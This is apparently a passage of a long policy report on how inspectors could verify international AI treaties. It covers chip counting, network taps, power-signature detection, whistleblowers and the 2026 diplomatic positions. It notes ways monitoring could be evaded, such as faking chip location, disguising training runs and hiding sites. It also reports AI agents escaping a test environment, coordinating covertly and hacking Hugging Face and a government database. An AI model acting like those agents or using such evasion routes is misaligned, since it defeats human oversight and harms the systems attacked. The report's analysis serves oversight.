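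The weak point is the test, since Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's observation that a model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge may still be harmless in practice. A government that wanted to keep its leading company at work could therefore easily dispute the results. It might also be judging its own company, since security rules could prevent foreign institutes from examining a model closely. Other countries would then have to take that government's word, which inspections are supposed to make unnecessary.

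The proposal includes routine or challenge inspections and suggests that an international institution might carry them out to reduce suspicion between states. It does not specify who could order them or whether a state could refuse. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. An audit reassures a rival government only if the developer cannot turn the auditor away, so a treaty built on audits would need to require developers to admit auditors, as well as set a standard to audit against.

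### How the designs compare

| Design | Who must join | Inspection without fresh consent | If a state refuses | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 draft agreement | United States and China | Continuous at declared sites; elsewhere only if both powers approve | Chips off, sanctions, possibly force | Largest sites on day 1, all within about two years of entry into force |
| MIRI's agency treaty | No state named | Continuous at declared sites; elsewhere by majority vote | Chips off, sanctions, possibly force | Register of chips within 120 days of entry into force |
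| Belfield | Chip-producing allies; China probably outside | None before the last phase | Loss of advanced chips | "Years or decades" |
| Scholefield and colleagues | United States and China | Routine or challenge inspections, terms left open | Left to the states themselves | No estimate |

The short times in the table are counted from entry into force, but neither of the institute's texts has a clause setting when that happens. For the November draft, the natural rule would be ratification by the United States and China, with other states joining afterwards. MIRI's agency treaty would need a more elaborate rule. If it didn't name the states that must ratify, it could take effect without either power, and if it named many, it could be left waiting for ratifications, as the test-ban treaty has been.

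Neither text provides for a preparatory commission. The November agreement assumes that governments will have trained staff and prepared sites beforehand, so that monitoring of every cluster above 10,000 H100s can begin on the first day. It outlines the steps before that, from a joint American-Chinese declaration through confidential exchanges of data to trials of the monitoring methods, but it gives no dates and acknowledges that the political will did not exist at the time of writing. If that will did appear, the two governments could probably assemble inspectors within months, as the United States did for the INF Treaty. An agency that had to recruit its own staff from dozens of countries would more likely need years, as the OPCW did.

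## What AI inspectors would check and whether the methods are ready

Inspectors need working methods as well as a right of entry. The IAEA opened without such methods and carried out its first inspection about five years later. An AI agency could begin inspections sooner after opening, because officials who enforce export controls already know how to count chips. But most proposed limits on AI depend on knowing what those chips have been computing, and nobody can yet reliably establish that if the owner wants to hide it.

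An AI treaty would probably need inspectors to find out where the large data centres are, how many chips they hold, whether any training run exceeded the limit, and whether developers tested their models as they claimed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors might do this and draws on published research and interviews with 18 experts. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, and it identifies six largely independent layers of verification. A literature review and interviews can identify promising ideas and obvious weaknesses, but cannot show that a device works. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

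### Finding large data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power to run 10,000 H100s. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure rests on that one analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

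Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. At the chip speeds used earlier for MIRI's draft, 10,000 undiscovered H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Two other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips more than three years.

Inspectors can also start by tracing chips. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although the sites it has mapped hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. New chips would be easier to track, because TSMC makes almost all of them and only three companies supply the fast memory they need.

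### Counting the chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how American officials or auditors could check exported chips, using methods that would take about a year to introduce. Before a visit, the operator sends an inventory and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records. The sample can be fairly small:

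*chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

*p* is the share of declared chips that are missing, and *n* is the number that inspectors check. If 1% were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. At five minutes a chip, the check would take a team of six about four hours.

A serial number does not prove that a working chip is present. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men replaced the missing servers with dummies carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet and test that the equipment runs.

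Between visits, an agency could check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This is cheap, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for MIRI by Scher and Thiergart (2024).

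### Working out what the chips have done

To check a limit on training, inspectors could keep accounts of computing much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium:

*unexplained computing = what the chips could have done − work that inspectors have verified*

A site has complied if the computing that inspectors cannot account for is too small for a banned run. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of that total, or 99.6% at a site with 100,000 H100s. If the limit were 10²⁷, neither site could reach it in a month, even if inspectors verified nothing. A treaty with a high limit could therefore work with much less precise instruments.

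Baker and colleagues' six layers would supply the evidence:

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness in late 2026 | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Undeclared work, false test results | Partly on sale, but too weak against a government | Secure designs, then new chips in data centres |
| Network taps | Undeclared work, from the data that chips exchange | Designs and simulations | Build the hardware, and match traffic to declared work |
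| Power meters and other sensors | Undeclared training, chips working harder than declared | Trials on a single chip and in simulation | Trials in working data centres, tamper-proof meters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors |
| Staff interviews | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | Agreed limits on the questions |
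| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | In use | Ways to convince other governments |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips were used. Each chip would run only approved system software, which would keep a signed record of the code and data the chip processed. But one government would have to trust chips that a rival's companies had designed or handled, and chip security has a mixed record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

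These features would also come too late. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If companies started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

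Network taps could be ready sooner because they can be added to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It turns all the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. By the same formula as for missing chips, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had falsified 0.1% of the records.

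Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested one in hardware. Their tap would miss work whose results never left the building, so inspectors would need other instruments inside it.

### Reading the power supply

Training draws power in a recognisable rhythm because the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second in a large run. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training slowed it considerably, and the software usually still detected it after learning from other disguises. *Verifying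 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to check whether a chip is doing the work its owner has declared.

Inspectors may not get close enough to clamp a probe onto every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore looked for the same rhythm in the power supply of an entire site. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without training. At that rate, each site would produce about three false alarms a day, but combining a day's readings cut the rate to 0.1%. Disguising training was possible but tended to be expensive. They had no measurements from a real data centre, where other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

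Trials in working data centres are the obvious next step, and they need no treaty. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that Australia should support voluntary trials. Australia has 160 data centres and no frontier developer to protect, but its AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate to work on verification. Funding is also short. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of devices in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware methods in 2025. The test-ban commission's yearly budget is more than ten times either sum.

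### Relying on people

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need little new technology, so these layers could be ready first. A secret training project also needs staff, and developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agency could meet employees regularly in private, offer rewards and keep reports anonymous, so a government breaking the treaty would have to worry that any employee might report it.

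It is hard to predict how well relying on informants would work. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme, despite the programme's huge staff, until two of its scientists defected. A government could also confine secret AI work to a small, closely watched group, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the research. Informants would be most useful alongside technical checks, because tampering with meters or chips also requires people who might report it.

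### Checking that a developer tested its model

A treaty might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the developer ran the agreed test on the model it actually uses. A chip feature called Confidential Computing could help. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the inspectors supply the encrypted questions, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. Neither side sees what the other supplied. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

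Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Within a few years, inspectors could probably confirm that a co-operative company had run a test, but passing the test would not prove that the model was safe.

### When access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart agree that most verification methods need years of research, but they are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about an early start. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could immediately begin counting chips, installing cameras, and checking that an operator's chips are wired in a way that prevents large training runs. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the site. The slow link would carry answers to users but not the much larger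 flow of data that a training run across many groups requires. Inspectors would not have to see any code, and operators could probably make the change by slightly modifying existing equipment.

A more sophisticated option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. If work began at the end of 2026, that version would be ready by the end of 2028, in time for an agency that opened around 2030.

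The two studies differ partly because they concern different agreements. Baker and colleagues want to let most AI work continue and keep it confidential, so their inspectors must learn what the chips are doing without seeing confidential details. Under a treaty that halted large training runs, inspectors could instead insist that operators split up the chips or switch them off, which is much easier to check. A strict treaty could therefore start with simpler methods than a permissive one, but it would cost companies far more, and governments would be less likely to sign it.

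### How many inspectors

No public list covers all the large AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which includes many that do no AI work and leaves out everything built since. If the world's 20.2 million AI chips were all in sites averaging 40,000 chips, there would be about 500 sites. Suppose that a team of six visits each of them every three months. If each visit takes ten working days, including travel, preparation and the report, an inspector could make about 15 a year and still have time for training and leave:

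*inspectors needed = sites × visits a year × team size ÷ visits per inspector = 500 × 4 × 6 ÷ 15 = 800*

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the chemical weapons inspectorate at about 100 people, so this agency would need eight times as many. Its 2,000 visits a year would be about two thirds of the IAEA's total. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Sites covered | Visits | Inspectors | Compared with the OPCW |
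|---|---|---|---|
| 50 largest | Every three months | 80 | Slightly fewer |
| 500 | Once a year | 200 | Twice as many |
| 500 | Every three months | 800 | 8 times |
| 1,325 | Every three months | 2,120 | 21 times |
| 500 | Two inspectors always on site | About 5,000 | 50 times |

The last row assumes that staffing one post around the clock takes five people. The November 2025 draft requires an American and a Chinese inspector at approved training runs, so it could come close to that row's staffing level if such runs were common.

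An agency could start with the 50 largest sites and a staff smaller than the OPCW's. To cover more sites without thousands of inspectors, it would need instruments that report continuously. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend relying mainly on remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. In their data on past treaties, inspectors who worked for an institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as those sent by individual states.

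Pay would be a smaller problem than the gap between official and industry salaries suggests, because counting chips and reading meters does not take a frontier engineer. If each team of six included one senior frontier engineer, the agency would need about 133 of them. At $500,000 each, the low end for such engineers, they would cost roughly $67 million a year. Paying all 800 inspectors that much would cost $400 million a year, close to the IAEA's regular budget. The agency should also avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

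### Secrets, military sites and copied models

Companies and governments will worry about what information inspectors could take away. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive data on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, while the host would control the room around them and everything that left it. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, would leave the room. AI systems might eventually do the analysis, since the two sides could wipe the systems' memory afterwards. Each side would also have to check every device, such as a network tap, for hidden functions that could be used for spying or sabotage.

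Even a power probe can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of the models running on them. In Gargiulo and Kulp's own tests, accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256 readings, so inspectors might manage with a less revealing probe. A whole-site meter, which needs only two readings a second, would probably reveal even less.

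The same worry is greater for military data centres. Managed access could protect much of the work, and tracking chips from the factory would show how many had gone to the armed forces. Declaring the sites would reveal targets to an enemy, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases. Some governments would still demand an exemption. It would be safe only if the exempt sites together had too few chips for a banned run, and the largest military data centres might well have enough.

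Inspectors can do little about a model once someone has copied its weights. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside a data centre that has strong security and that inspectors monitor closely. Chip security features could eventually add a second barrier by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could run them. Neither measure would affect models that companies have already released for anyone to download.

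### Why the checks get harder each year

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for an agency that may not open until 2030 or later. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train at the end of 2026 will take about 4 × 10²⁴ five years later. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would then need less than five days to train it, instead of more than three years. Lowering the limit each year would keep equally dangerous models under the ban, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

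Baker and colleagues accept that inspections probably cannot stop a given AI ability from eventually spreading. They would focus inspections on the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before those models' abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments to improve algorithms.

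## Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

Inspectors could start with simple methods such as counting chips, but only where governments let them in, and neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to do so. In the second half of 2026, political leaders, scientists and companies issued many statements about controlling frontier AI, mostly asking for testing, common standards or incident reports. The closest any group of governments has come to inspection is a proposal to explore an institution that could help with verification.

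### Twenty countries and an institution to explore

That proposal is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders and ministers had signed when Finland published it on 21 September. The signatories cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

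This commits the signatories to very little. Exploring an institution falls far short of negotiating one, and "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to running an inspectorate. If a model crossed a danger threshold, the institution would call a meeting, but the signatories do not suggest that it could stop the developer or send inspectors. They want testing to be mandatory, but they ask this of companies, which cannot bind one another.

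The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No permanent member of the Security Council was on the September list, and neither were India, Japan or South Korea. Other leaders can still sign the statement. Of the five governments that could run Belfield's proposed chip agreement, only the Netherlands had signed.

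Middle powers can produce a treaty without the great powers. Canada and Norway, which both signed the call, led the talks that banned landmines in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A landmine ban is useful in any country that gives up its mines, but an AI agency founded by the call's 20 signatories would have few frontier developers to inspect.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

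France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) traces the meeting to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government health statistics database. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that year's General Assembly, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

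France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's responsibilities because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council would have to accept that argument before it could impose duties under Chapter VII.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Council for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share news of safety incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that managing the risks was a global task, bigger than any one company. Both promised that their companies would slow down if they recognised a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

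None of the requests reported from the meeting involved inspectors, though OpenAI's leaders had suggested in 2023 a body that could inspect systems and require audits. Incident reporting is much easier for a company to accept, because the company usually decides what counts as an incident and writes the report.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had said the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and that the country was well ahead of China and would stay there. A year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Kratsios had said that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. His tone had softened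 slightly by 2026, since he now accepted dialogue, but the American position on an international agency had not changed.

China's leaders, by contrast, have favoured international rules for some time. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share technology and align national rules, with developing countries in mind, which would not require inspectors. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

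China's support for global rules is only weak evidence that it would admit inspectors. While the United States is certain to reject an international body, China can endorse one without having to admit inspectors. If the United States agreed to one, China might have second thoughts, as the Americans did over chemical inspections.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days after the Council met, the United States and China announced a narrower agreement, following a meeting of their presidents in Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI". The White House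 promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it in November.

Commentators likened the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. A hotline is also weak evidence that inspections will soon follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, but American inspectors did not reach Soviet missile bases until 1988.

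The plan for November looked more substantial at first. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel, said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the Dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could lay useful groundwork, as the meetings between Argentine and Brazilian nuclear experts did.

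Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. China's foreign ministry said that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account. The article also mentions no separate session of the Dialogue, so the promised November exchange may have been only the presidents' conversation.

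The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to inspect, because a commander can keep a human in the chain of command during a visit and remove the human later by changing a setting. Counting chips or reading power meters would not reveal the change.

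On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left open. The United States could one day offer to loosen those controls if China accepted inspections. But Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. If that continues, the United States will have less to offer in such a deal.

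### A UN framework within a year

Neither the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance nor its scientific panel has any right to send people into a company or a data centre. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced at the Dialogue's first meeting in July, none of which deals with verification. They include a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects.

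Guterres became more ambitious in November. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on the 23rd, he urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks".

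For frontier AI, Guterres asked only for a framework, not a treaty, although "oversight" and "verify" sound close to inspection. Such a framework could consist entirely of voluntary principles. In the same speech to the Council, he again called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument against autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The talks on autonomous weapons are a warning about how long it can take for treaty negotiations to start. Government experts have been discussing the subject since 2017, and Guterres called for a ban in 2019, but in November 2026 he was still asking states to start negotiating.

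At the Barbados summit, developing countries wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks, but also investment and shared pools of AI chips so that every country could build and use the technology. An inspection agency would need their votes in the General Assembly and would probably have to offer them similar benefits, as the IAEA offered nuclear technology in the 1950s.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December, before the deadline. The Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December, when eight candidates were under consideration, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). One candidate had called in September for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported. The candidates that month also included Rafael Grossi, the head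 of the IAEA, who has dealt with states that shut inspectors out. Any permanent member can veto a candidate, so the United States or China could block one who seemed likely to push for inspections against its wishes. The next secretary-general can call meetings and commission studies, but only member states can start treaty negotiations.

### Europe, Britain and Russia

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the September call for a possible international institution. Eighteen days later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the European Union's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The two positions are compatible, but Virkkunen's suggests the Commission does not consider a new agency urgent.

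The AI Act is closer to a binding inspection right than anything in the 2026 statements. It lets the Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model sold in Europe, obtain access to the model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. But it does not cover military systems, or models that a company develops purely for research and never puts on the European market. Like any domestic regulator's power, it also could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

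France did not sign the September call but launched its own statement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, so the testing promise gives evaluators no access they don't already have.

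Britain plans to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The prime minister's office says Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes the United States, China, Russia and India and is far smaller than the General Assembly. But it has no power to make treaties, and because it works by consensus, Britain would have to persuade an American government that opposes global rules. A compact could still give negotiators a starting point if it set out what the independent checks should cover.

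Russia matters more for its Security Council veto than for its data centres. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He said verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible, because developers keep their most advanced work secret and the technology spreads quickly to a huge number of users. This is one expert's view, not official policy. As in the comparison with biological weapons, his objection applies much less to monitoring only the largest training runs.

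### Companies, scientists and British testers

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House that committed them to voluntary safety measures but had no formal means of enforcement. Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded to that approach and to the summer's incidents with an open letter on 13 October. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they considered voluntary commitments inadequate.

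The scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Developers would initially have to isolate such systems from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The body would also keep a register of significant security incidents, which it would eventually publish. This proposal is narrower than a limit on training and might be easier to agree on, because no government wants an AI system to escape from a test and attack its hospitals. But someone would have to check that developers had isolated their systems, and the proposal as reported does not give inspectors a right to enter their facilities to do so.

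Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. His argument makes it easier for a government to leave the problem to companies and national regulators. Even if he is right, outside checks may still be necessary, since inspectors in other industries spend much of their time looking for engineering failures.

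The risk of relying on voluntary access became obvious the same autumn, when the Trump administration temporarily prevented American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. It lifted the block on 11 October. Britain is one of the closest American allies, its institute is one of the most experienced at testing, and companies had been working with it willingly, but its access still depended on decisions in Washington. Under a treaty with binding inspection rights, the block would have been a breach, and other members could have demanded an explanation.

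### What is missing before negotiations can start

| Initiative | Backers | United States and China | Nearest thing to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Neither | Exploring an institution to "enable verification" |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September | Two governments | Both | Exchanging test methods |
| White House accord, September | Six companies | United States | Voluntary safety measures |
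| Scientists' letter, October | About 400 researchers | Neither government | Independent oversight of containment |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Neither | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| UN framework, proposed November | Guterres | Neither committed | Independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain | Neither committed | Independent checks |

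Only the Dialogue has both governments' backing, and they have described it as an exchange of views. The proposals that come closest to verification are from people and countries with few frontier data centres to open to inspectors.

None of these initiatives contains a mandate to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The UN General Assembly could adopt such a mandate by vote, and it can act quickly without the great powers. In December 2016 it decided to hold talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and states agreed on the text the following July. But no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined the treaty, and an AI treaty made the same way would probably lack the leading AI powers. A joint announcement of talks by the United States and China would matter more than a large majority in the General Assembly.

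Governments would also have to agree on what the treaty should limit. The September call is mainly about testing before release, the scientists' letter about containing systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and the Shenzhen agreement about military decisions. Each would require different inspections. An inspector who checks containment needs to see a laboratory's network connections, and one who enforces a limit on training needs to know how many chips a site has and what they are computing. Until governments choose, engineers cannot know which instruments to finish first.

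A joint study of verification, like the one that preceded the biological weapons talks, would be a useful next step and would not require anyone to accept inspectors. The UN scientific panel could run it, although American and Chinese officials would probably trust a study more if their own engineers took part. The two governments could add it to the Dialogue's agenda when their presidents meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

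### What could change the American position

Trump has consistently opposed global regulation but has been more open to agreements with China. He rejected global rules on 22 September and had agreed to the Dialogue with Xi by the 25th. On 19 November he again opposed global regulation while endorsing minimum guardrails with China. If the American position changes during his presidency, it will probably move towards an arrangement with China, without a UN agency. It could change quickly, as the Soviet position did under Gorbachev.

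Trump's main stated reason for rejecting limits is that the United States is ahead. If American officials came to think China was about to catch up, they might prefer limits on both countries to an open race, but they might equally decide to race harder. Bessent has already called Chinese models dangerous, said they are being used in cyberattacks, and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead.

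The July attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether an incident can change American policy. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 AI agents took part. The attack helped put AI on the Security Council's agenda, and in November California sued OpenAI over it, the Los Angeles Times reported. But Kratsios and Trump rejected global governance two months after the attack, and Trump did so again in November. An American company's agents had attacked a company based in New York, so Washington could treat the attack as a domestic matter. That would be harder if one power's AI did serious damage in the other's territory. Such an incident could lead to talks on inspections, but it could also make each government less willing to admit the other's experts.

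The presidential election of November 2028 offers another chance, because Trump cannot run again. A new president can quickly reverse the American position on a negotiation. In 2006 the United States cast the General Assembly's only vote against starting work on an arms trade treaty. Three years later, under President Obama, it agreed to negotiate, and the assembly adopted the treaty in 2013. But the Senate never approved it, and Trump withdrew American support in 2019. Timing is also a problem. If talks moved at the pace of the INF talks that resumed in 1985, they would have to start at least four months before the new president takes office in January 2029 to lead to inspections by the end of 2031.

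Any president would then need two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so the treaty would need votes from both. New START won 13 Republican votes in 2010 and passed with only a few to spare, even though it renewed inspections that the Senate had accepted long before and did not apply to private companies. An AI treaty would open some of the country's most valuable companies to foreign inspectors, and senators would hear from those companies before voting. Altman and Amodei have asked for international standards, which may make some senators more willing to listen. Their support would help much more if they also told the Senate that they would let inspectors into their own data centres.

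## How often and how fast: comparing the cases and dating an AI agency

Governments have not opened talks on an AI inspection treaty, so any estimate of when a first inspection could happen has to come from past cases, and it depends heavily on which cases are used. No attempt to found a new global agency led to an inspection within five years of the start of talks. Two-country treaties usually led to inspections within that time once both governments wanted a deal, and inspectors entered Iraq, Syria and Iran even faster.

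### Thirteen attempts since 1946

The table lists thirteen attempts to create or impose inspection rights. "Great powers" means the five permanent members of the Security Council. The table includes START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that New START later replaced. MIRI notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years and that it took effect only in 1994. Leaving it out would make missile treaties seem quicker to negotiate and bring into force than they were.

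| Case | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | First inspection | Parties | Ratifications needed | Existing secretariat | Great powers open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
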